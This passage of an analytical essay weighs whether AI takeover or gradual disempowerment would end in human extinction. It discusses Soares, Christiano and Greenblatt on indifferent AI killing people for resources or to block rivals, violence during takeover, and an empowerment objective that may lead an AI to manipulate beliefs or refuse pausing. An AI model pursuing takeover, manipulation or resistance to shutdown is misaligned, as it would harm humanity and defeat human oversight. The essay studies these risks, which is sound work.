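RAND concluded that extinction would not be plausible in its scenarios unless someone intended it, but it was considering a world in which people could still notice and stop a dangerous project. After a takeover, they could not. An AI with no objective concerning human extinction might then cause it, much as a construction company destroys an ants' nest. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can be useful for many different objectives, but add that this doesn't mean every capable AI would seek power.

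In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two main reasons to expect an indifferent AI to kill people. One is that the AI could use the matter and energy that sustain human life for other things. The other is that people who have built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could become a rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring everyone well enough to prevent this.

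In economics, the principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. So it doesn't show that AI systems would gain more by trading with people than by killing them, as is commonly argued. If the land that feeds one person could power machines that do the work of a thousand, an AI would lose by leaving the land to that person in exchange for one person's work. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the book, makes the more general point that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem.

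The argument from trade is therefore weak once machines can do everything people can. Most remaining horses are alive because people like having them, and Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people in the same way would not kill them.

### How industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable

Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Machines could build factories and power stations to produce more machines, and the growth could continue until it changed the whole planet.

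Heat would be one cause of death. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and sends the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If nuclear or fusion plants added *H* watts per square metre, the planet would have to warm until it radiated that heat as well. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the new temperature in kelvins would be roughly

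*T* = 255 × (1 + *H*/240)^¼

where 255 K is the temperature at which the Earth now radiates to space. For 20 °C of warming, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say would make the planet largely uninhabitable, *T* is 275 and *H* is about 85. Over the whole surface, that comes to about 43,000 terawatts, some 2,000 times as much power as people use today. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which traps heat, so less power might be enough.

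Energy use would take almost 400 years to increase 2,000-fold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and 11 years if it doubled every year. No economy as a whole has ever grown that fast, partly because it takes decades to raise and train a worker. An economy in which machines made more machines would not have that limit, although it would still need time to mine materials and build factories.

Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since the Earth already absorbs most of the light that falls on them, but they would compete with crops for land. Collectors in space could instead cool the Earth, and Soares points out that it would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with them. Greenblatt also mentions that AI systems might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials.

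Any of these changes would reach people who had survived by living on remote islands or growing their own food, so industrial expansion would be a common-cause failure, like a release of extremely strong greenhouse gases. Physics can explain how it would kill people, but whether it would happen depends on how fast an economy of machines could grow and whether the systems running it had any reason to limit the damage.

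### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's post that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50 percent than 99 percent. He argued mainly that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Protecting the Earth well enough for people to survive might delay the AI's industrial growth by about a month. He estimated that killing people would gain the AI only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion of everything it could eventually obtain in space.

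A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano notes that humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment and on many less important aims. If an AI gave human survival even a tiny weight, it might likewise be willing to use the resources needed to keep humans alive.

The same reasoning applies to the two benefits that Soares describes. Soares recalls, without having checked recently, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. Christiano calls this one-time gain a rounding error. On the risk that people build a rival AI, another participant in the discussion replied that even several AI guards for every person would use a tiny share of the available resources.

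But an AI that gave no weight to human survival would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice for it. Soares's post deals only with such an AI. He believes that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He also thinks that an AI might care about something resembling people and replace us with whatever satisfied that preference better. Christiano considers Soares much too confident, because preferences form in messy ways and an AI could easily end up with some concern for the civilisation that made it.

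How much an AI would need to care about people to keep them alive depends on how it weighs them against other things. Suppose it valued each person as much as ten stars, and keeping everyone alive meant giving up a galaxy of 100 billion stars. It would value eight billion people as much as 80 billion stars, so it would let them die, even if the galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach. If each additional galaxy mattered less to the AI than the last, which economists call diminishing returns, it might spare them, because losing one galaxy would matter little to it. Christiano's comparison with human spending works best if AI systems have preferences of this kind.

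Competition could greatly increase the share of resources an AI system would lose by sparing people. Suppose two equal AI systems each double their industrial output every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half the output of the other. Its share of the total falls from one-half to one-third, a loss of a sixth of everything available rather than a billionth. If both systems agreed to pause, neither would lose its share. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one system to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such a conflict.

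Estimating the risk from competition among AI systems requires a social model, even though people no longer make the decisions. The model would have to cover whether the systems could make agreements, detect cheating and punish it. Nobody has data on how such systems would behave, although economists have studied similar problems among companies and states.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and on average about 50 percent of the people alive at the time would die. The table shows how three causes contribute to the estimate.

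| Cause | Share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% on average | 15% |
| Violence while taking or keeping power | About 25% on average, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction |
| An AI's active preference for killing people or changing them beyond recognition | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

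The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die, for a total of about 50 percent.

The estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 percent chance that AI systems would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. This motivation could come from their training, or from a hope of reward from others who cared about people, such as aliens the systems might meet later. Greenblatt then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the systems were competing, were too impatient to accept a delay, or never got round to acting on such a minor aim. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or about a 70 percent chance that a small motivation would exist and be enough.

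A commenter on the notes accepts most of this reasoning but puts the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent lowers the result from about 70 percent to 12 percent. If the rest of the estimate stayed in proportion, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone would rise from 15 percent to about 44 percent. Neither figure is based on observations of superintelligent AI, because none exists. Evidence about how training shapes an AI's objectives would therefore be more useful than more calculations about industry.

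Greenblatt expects less powerful AI systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to secure control in any other way. A very powerful system could take control without killing many people. Failed attempts could also kill many people. This kind of violence could cause a collapse, but on Greenblatt's figures it is a minor cause of extinction. A weak AI might need human allies for a time and would be the most likely to depend on human workers, so it would have reasons not to kill everyone.

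Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The estimates use an unusual definition of extinction. They count people who agree to have their minds copied into computers as alive, so humanity might not count as extinct even if no living member of *Homo sapiens* remained. They include only deaths within 300 years of the takeover, and they treat some forced changes to people's minds as deaths, even if their bodies survive.

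The 300-year limit matters because survivors might not be safe after that. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motivation to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and house them in a shelter. Everyone would then depend on that AI's continued support. If the chance of the AI ending that support were 1 in 1,000 each year, humanity would have a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years.

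## Gradual loss of human control to AI

People could hand power to AI a little at a time, without AI systems ever seizing it. A company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and voters ask AI whom to believe. After enough such decisions, people could have little influence left. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nearly every step depends on prices, laws and habits, so a physical model is of little use except for assessing claims that people would die.

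### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Unhappy people can therefore put pressure on institutions by striking, shopping elsewhere, emigrating or refusing orders. If AI could do everything that institutions now need people for, institutions could ignore people with little harm to themselves.

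The change in the economy starts when employers find AI cheaper than staff. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes an extreme case in which wages fall to the minimum workers need to survive, or to nothing if human labour can no longer compete. People might still have income from property or the state. But AI would also make more of the decisions about what to buy, build and invest in, so the economy would respond less to what people want.

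A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to please its citizens. *Position* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, and recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. The comparison is better evidence that citizens would lose political influence than that they would become destitute. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where populations have grown several-fold since the oil industry began. But rentier states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. If AI ran the security forces, soldiers could no longer stop a government by refusing to fire on a crowd.

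Culture changes as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and as more people confide in it. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to spread less well, because they need living people to pass them on. AI could spread such ideas without relying on people to do so. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people's beliefs might eventually depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to most.

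A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to correct losses in the others. Suppose voters want to tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. The companies can pay lobbyists to oppose the tax, and they control the systems that many voters ask for advice. The government may also hesitate to upset its main source of revenue. Without the tax, people have even less money to spend on the next campaign.

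*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal structure for AI agents called the A-corp, argues that although AI may come to control much of the economy, people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate it, and governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Democracies' treatment of pensioners gives this some support, since pensioners receive a great deal of public money although most no longer work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no democracy has yet had to support a population whose labour nobody needed.

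Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly that people across the whole world could be permanently disempowered. Showing that people delegate decisions to AI is not enough to establish this because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to overrule an AI system, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only if people lose all such ways of reversing it.

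Kulveit and colleagues add that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources. In their bleakest scenario, people have as little say over their lives as cattle on an industrial farm. That comparison fits disempowerment better than extinction, since farmers keep large numbers of cattle alive.

### Harms that accumulate until a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller harms that weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

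Moderate harms could matter a great deal by making a society less resilient. Suppose that a society can absorb any shock smaller than *R*, which measures its resilience, and that the chance of a larger shock in any year is *e*^(−*R*). If *R* is 5, the chance is 0.7 percent. If a series of harms, none of them catastrophic, reduces *R* to 3, the chance rises to 5 percent, even though the shocks are no bigger than before.

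Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, a "perfect storm" called MISTER (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement). In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

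An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people trust one another too little to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The perfect storm ends in unrecoverable collapse. This differs from gradual disempowerment, because people can remain disempowered only if the AI systems that replaced them keep working, and here those systems fail along with the power grid. The survivors could be hungry and badly governed, but there might be no powerful AI left to stop them from taking charge again.

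Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses ended in neither extinction nor a permanent loss of civilisation. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild. World output passed its pre-pandemic level within about two years. A better argument could start from the scenario's claim that AI maintains itself in 2040, which may leave few people who know how to restart the machinery, but she would still need to show that people could not relearn those skills over several generations.

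### How people without jobs might run out of food

Some accounts of gradual loss of control end in extreme poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work, and people then can't afford what they need to survive. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), however, says that an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak but "not yet a global threat to human survival".

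Everyone would die only if people everywhere lost food, land or a habitable environment. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which landowners in more and more regions find that solar panels and other equipment for machines pay better than crops. Food becomes scarce, and pollution that doesn't harm machines poisons people in some places. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of farming ending worldwide, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

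Competition with machines for land would have a historical parallel. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how, for most of history, land was scarce and populations grew until ordinary people earned just enough to survive. In purely economic terms, one more person was "dispensable". Machines that competed with people for land could put them in a similar position, and could multiply much faster than a human population.

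The price of food shows when this competition would become deadly. If a hectare of farmland feeds *n* people, rents for *r* a year and costs *k* a year to farm, a year's food for one person costs at least

(*r* + *k*)/*n*

Suppose a hectare feeds ten people and costs $2,000 a year to farm, before rent. At a rent of $1,000 a year, food costs $300 per person. If AI companies bid the rent up to $100,000, food would cost $10,200 per person, and a person with an income of $5,000 couldn't buy enough to live on.

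People without jobs could still eat if they owned a little farmland or shares in AI companies, or if they got enough help from the state. Unemployment would therefore lead to mass starvation only if people also lost their property and public support, or if neither kept up with the price of food. A very small tax could feed everyone in an economy ten times the size of today's if land stayed cheap, but the same growth might make land expensive.

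High prices would do little direct harm to small-scale farmers who grow their own food. Someone would have to take or ruin their land, which requires force or a change in the law rather than a rise in prices. Powerful buyers and governments have often evicted such farmers. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean live almost entirely outside the world economy. They keep their island partly because India forbids outsiders to land there, but a government that no longer cared about people might lift that ban.

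Humans could avoid extinction with very little land. At ten people per hectare, Rodriguez's upper threshold of 80,000 people could live on 80 square kilometres, less than a millionth of the Earth's land. To cause extinction, a machine economy would have to take or spoil nearly all the places where people could farm, fish or hunt, including land of little use to machines.

ARCHES provides the most convincing account of how that could happen. If people could no longer stop a machine economy, its resource use and waste would endanger them by default. They would be safe only if the leading companies agreed to provide something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons other than people's economic value. Pollution or heat from industry could reach even villages that produced all their own food, as it could after a takeover.

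Kulveit and colleagues show why people might have to compete with machines for resources, but not why they would lose all of them. The taxonomy describes a world that abandons farming, but doesn't establish that every region would do so. In both accounts, whether humans then die out depends on much the same things as it would after a sudden takeover, namely how far industry expands and whether the systems in charge have any reason to leave people enough to live on. Gradual disempowerment is another way AI could gain control, so it could add to the total risk of extinction, but the chance that humans would die out afterwards is just as uncertain.

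### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both treat society as too passive. He says their scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a response that reduces it. Although the scenarios cover politics, economics and culture, he considers them technologically deterministic because the people in them mostly watch as AI changes the world around them.

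How people interpret AI may matter as much as what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a public that blames AI for a wave of redundancies may demand restrictions even if bad management was the real cause.

People also organise against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička imagines politics dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or profits depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it. Feelings towards AI could deepen the division. Children who grow up with a robot companion may become attached to it and later defend AI, or may resent how it controlled them and later oppose AI.

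Countries are also likely to respond differently. The European Union has strong workers' rights and strict rules on AI, China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

He calls one possible result a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development beyond which change becomes extremely rapid. In a social singularity, people's expectation of that threshold changes society suddenly, and enough to redirect how they develop, use or govern AI. This could happen before the technological singularity and even prevent it, so a forecast of AI dominance might turn out to be false because it was widely believed.

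Kasirzadeh's paper addresses part of this criticism. It mentions negative feedback, allows for temporary recoveries, and says that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as harms accumulate. It also includes conflict, but mostly as something that makes matters worse. For instance, citizens who resist surveillance provoke governments into watching them more closely.

The earlier calculation can include both views. Suppose that resilience starts at 5, that harms reduce it by 0.2 a year, and that people repair a share *ρ* of the lost resilience each year. With no repair, resilience is gone after 25 years. With repair, it settles at

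*R* = 5 − 0.2/*ρ*

which is 4 if *ρ* is 20 percent, but only 1 if *ρ* is 5 percent. Jedlička is right that leaving out repair makes collapse look inevitable. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that *ρ* itself falls as trust and institutions decay, and if it falls far enough, resilience runs out after all.

Kulveit and colleagues could give an even stronger reply, that resistance works partly because institutions need people. The screenwriters could win concessions because studios could not yet make their programmes without them. A strike by unemployed people would not disrupt production, and a riot is much less threatening to a government with an automated police force. Jedlička himself accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

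This reply is strong against resistance that comes late, but people can also act while employers and governments still need them. A social singularity would be an early response of this kind, because it depends on what people expect AI to do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would notice their loss of influence early enough to reverse it. If living standards kept rising in the meantime, many might see no reason to object.

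Earlier resistance doesn't necessarily mean lower risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of permanent disempowerment is 30 percent if nobody resists. A successful movement reduces it to 10 percent, but a failed one gives governments an excuse to automate their police and raises it to 50 percent. If the movement has a 60 percent chance of success, the overall risk is 26 percent. If it has a 40 percent chance, the overall risk is 34 percent. In this example, resistance lowers the overall risk only if it is more likely to succeed than fail, and in either case the risk could end up 20 percentage points higher or lower than it would have been without resistance.

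Jedlička doesn't claim to know which is more likely. He says the outcomes of such conflicts are indeterminate, that suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might drift towards disempowerment for a long time before any unrest broke out. He also doesn't rule out an attempted takeover by AI. His criticism makes a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment less plausible, but provides little evidence that the total risk is lower. Differences between countries probably reduce the chance that everyone loses influence together, unless competition forces the more careful countries to copy the others. But violent conflict over AI could raise the total risk if it led to a nuclear war or the release of a pathogen.

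### Measuring a loss of influence

People can respond in time only if they can tell that they are losing influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to learn how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, find the thresholds beyond which that influence is badly compromised, and test possible remedies.

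*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first large, systematic study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It covers "situational disempowerment", which affects individuals, such as when they come to hold false beliefs about reality. Some users treated the assistant as an authority, and some asked it for complete scripts for personal decisions and appeared to follow them word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for uncertain reasons. These results are early evidence about personal dependence, but they don't show whether people as a group are losing influence over companies or governments, which could happen even if every user remained well informed.

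*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a mathematical index for a person who takes advice from an AI. In simplified notation, disempowerment at time *t* is

*D*ₜ = *V*₀ − E[*V*ₜ]

where *V*₀ is what the person could have achieved without the AI, and E[*V*ₜ] is what they can expect to achieve after relying on it until time *t*. Both use the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 100 units of value alone and can now expect 70, the index is 30. It can be negative if the advice is good. The analysis covers people whose goals stay the same while their power to achieve them declines, and leaves changes in the goals themselves to future work. Those changes are central to Kulveit and colleagues' concern about culture.

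Researchers could also make increasing human power part of an AI's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tests one such objective, a measure of people's combined power. This objective gives the AI many desirable incentives, but the AI may also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. It may also take power from some people to give more to others, so the total could rise while particular groups lose power.

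Few formal models follow the process as far as extinction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who keep AI systems aligned by repeatedly correcting them. As the number of systems grows, each one receives less correction. People may also leave the work to others, because they benefit from it whether or not they contribute. If AI can outgrow the human population and coexistence requires some alignment, the model's human population falls to zero. This result follows from the assumptions, but like the zero populations in HANDY, it doesn't identify what would kill the last people.

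Models that average over everyone can also exaggerate a decline. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose abilities when they delegate tasks, with scenarios for calculators, Roman slavery and AI in 2030. Under the same conditions, people can end up with high or low ability, depending on how much they had at the start. The model predicts a greater loss when it treats everyone as identical than when it simulates varied individuals, some of whom remain highly capable while others become dependent. Extinction risk depends much more on the people who can still feed themselves without AI than on average ability.

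## How the distinction changes forecasts, values and priorities

Someone who thinks a global catastrophe is likely can still think human extinction is very unlikely. But many published forecasts combine extinction with outcomes that some people would survive, and readers often mistake the result for a forecast of extinction alone. How bad a disaster would be and which precautions are worth paying for also depend on whether anyone would survive.

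### Forecasting catastrophe and extinction separately

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk, with separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that at least 10 percent of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant that the world population fell below 5,000, which is looser than the strict definition because a few thousand people could still be alive.

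The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a very good record on questions about the near future (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The experts' median estimates were a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' were 9 percent and 1 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2023).

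Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough idea of what the group believed about *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. This gives 30 percent for the experts and 11 percent for the superforecasters. The experts thought a catastrophe was 2.2 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and about 2.7 times as likely to end in extinction. Together, these differences make their estimate of extinction six times as high.

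The gap was much wider for engineered pandemics. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converted the tournament's forecasts into yearly risks. The experts' estimate of the extra chance of dying was about 20 times the superforecasters' estimate, and their estimate of the chance of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the Institute had asked only about deaths, it would have missed most of this disagreement.

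Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the evidence on survivors. A commenter on the Institute's announcement points out that the superforecasters thought nuclear war 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 percent, more than five times Ord's estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe of any kind. Yet even in the most pessimistic studies of nuclear winter, enough food remains for more than a billion people.

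There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks. The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement and about half of them dropped out. Few participants changed their minds, although the Institute paid them for persuading others.

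Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the medians are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. This gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence of skill at judging what would happen to the last survivors of a disaster.

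### When a survey combines extinction with disempowerment

The largest surveys of AI researchers do not separate the outcomes in this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. In one version, the outcome was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

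AI Impacts, which runs the series, collected answers to the next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent and that the average was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, about a quarter of researchers gave at least a 25 percent chance. Only 10 percent of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

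These surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take very bad outcomes seriously, but they do not show how likely the researchers think extinction is, because the question combines it with disempowerment. One researcher might put extinction at 9 percent and disempowerment at 1 percent, while another puts extinction at 0.1 percent and disempowerment at 9.9 percent. Both would answer "10 percent", though their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 90. If the whole 10 percent were for AI takeovers, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 2.5 percent. The median could also have risen only because researchers became more concerned about disempowerment.

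The question is unclear about which outcomes it covers. A researcher who expected AI to cause an unrecoverable collapse that left no working AI to rule anyone might or might not count that as disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead that asking the question in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the combined question to 241 language models from 33 developers, rather than to people. The headline figure matches the latest median from surveys of researchers, but this is hardly independent support, since language models learn from text that discusses those surveys.

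A 10 percent forecast can also refer to extinction alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This is a far stronger claim than the median forecast in the AI Impacts survey because it covers a narrower outcome and a much shorter time.

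Even careful writers confuse extinction and collapse. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, a figure that includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction. Leigh makes the same mistake in his lecture at the University of Tasmania, where he defines extinction as the complete loss of the species and then gives Ord's 1 in 6 as its probability.

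### Two hazards

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of hazards, as this invented example shows. Hazard A is fairly likely to cause a global catastrophe but very unlikely to kill everyone. Hazard B is much less likely to happen but much more likely to kill everyone if it does. The last row assumes a world population of 8.2 billion and a billion deaths in any catastrophe that does not end in extinction.

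| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction if the catastrophe happens | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall chance of extinction | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 101 million | 17 million |

A is ten times as likely as B to be a catastrophe, but B is ten times as likely to end in extinction. Someone who wanted to save as many living people as possible would start with A, while someone who cared most about the survival of the species would start with B.

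Including unrecoverable collapse can change the order again. If 5 percent of A's catastrophes and 1 percent of B's lead to unrecoverable collapse, the chance of either extinction or unrecoverable collapse is 0.51 percent for A and 0.11 percent for B. A would then come first on a list of "existential risks", even though B is still the greater extinction risk.

Such rankings could easily change because they depend on the numbers people know least about. If 1 percent of A's catastrophes ended in extinction, rather than 0.1 percent, the two hazards would be equally likely to kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can separate existential risks from lesser global catastrophes so neatly, given that economists struggle to forecast a country's output a year ahead. They are right that a tenfold error in *e* is easy to make, but combining the outcomes would only hide it. The example shows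 why a better estimate of *e* would be useful.

### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is much worse than a disaster with survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills them all. Nearly everyone agrees that peace is best and extinction is worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

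Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the first war would kill 8.1 billion, and the second would kill only 82 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so the last 82 million deaths would also prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

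This argument relies on what the survivors go on to do. Let *N* be the value of the lives of everyone now alive, *V* the value of all later lives if there is peace, and *s* the share of *V* that would still come about after the war with survivors. Moving from peace to that war loses

0.99*N* + (1 − *s*)*V*

and killing the survivors as well loses a further

0.01*N* + *sV*

If *V* is far larger than *N*, the second loss is greater only when *s* is more than about one-half. If recovery would restore the whole future and failure to recover would leave almost none of it, then *s* is the chance of recovery, and Parfit is right only if recovery is more likely than not. Historical evidence can't establish that, because no past disaster has killed anything like 99 percent of humanity.

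Psychologists have put a similar comparison to members of the public. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people did not initially think extinction uniquely bad, but that more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long term or told them that the future would be very good. Cremer and Kemp note that such answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

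### Replies to Parfit

Parfit reaches his conclusion by assuming that it would be a loss if future people never existed. People who hold person-affecting views reject this assumption. On the strictest such view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Preventing future generations would therefore not count as a harm, and the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people would be 99 times the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

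People with such views can still think extinction would be terrible. According to Cremer and Kemp, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no value, and points out that people commonly talk about being good ancestors. He also accepts that the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, has difficulties.

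David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of longtermism, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count but questions how many there will be. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he shows that people who think extinction risk is high should expect a short future. If humanity faces a 1 in 6 risk of extinction every century, it will survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average to six. The gain is one century however high the risk is, because every later century still carries the same risk.

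Preventing extinction now has enormous value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a 1 in 6 risk of extinction this century would add about 1,700 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad doubts that there is good enough reason to expect such a fall.

Parfit's conclusion depends on a long future as well as a recovery. Suppose that humanity would last only another 500 years. With peace, a constant population of 8.2 billion would live a total of 4.1 trillion person-years. If the 82 million survivors of the war increased their numbers by 0.5 percent a year, they and their descendants would live about 183 billion, less than 5 percent as many. The difference between peace and the war with survivors would then be far greater than the difference between that war and extinction, even though the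 population was recovering.

Others agree with Parfit about the value of the future but consider an unrecoverable collapse about as bad as extinction, and Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe include both. If survivors could never rebuild and nearly all of *V* depended on advanced technology, *s* would be close to zero, and the war that killed 99 percent of people would do almost as much damage as the war that killed everyone.

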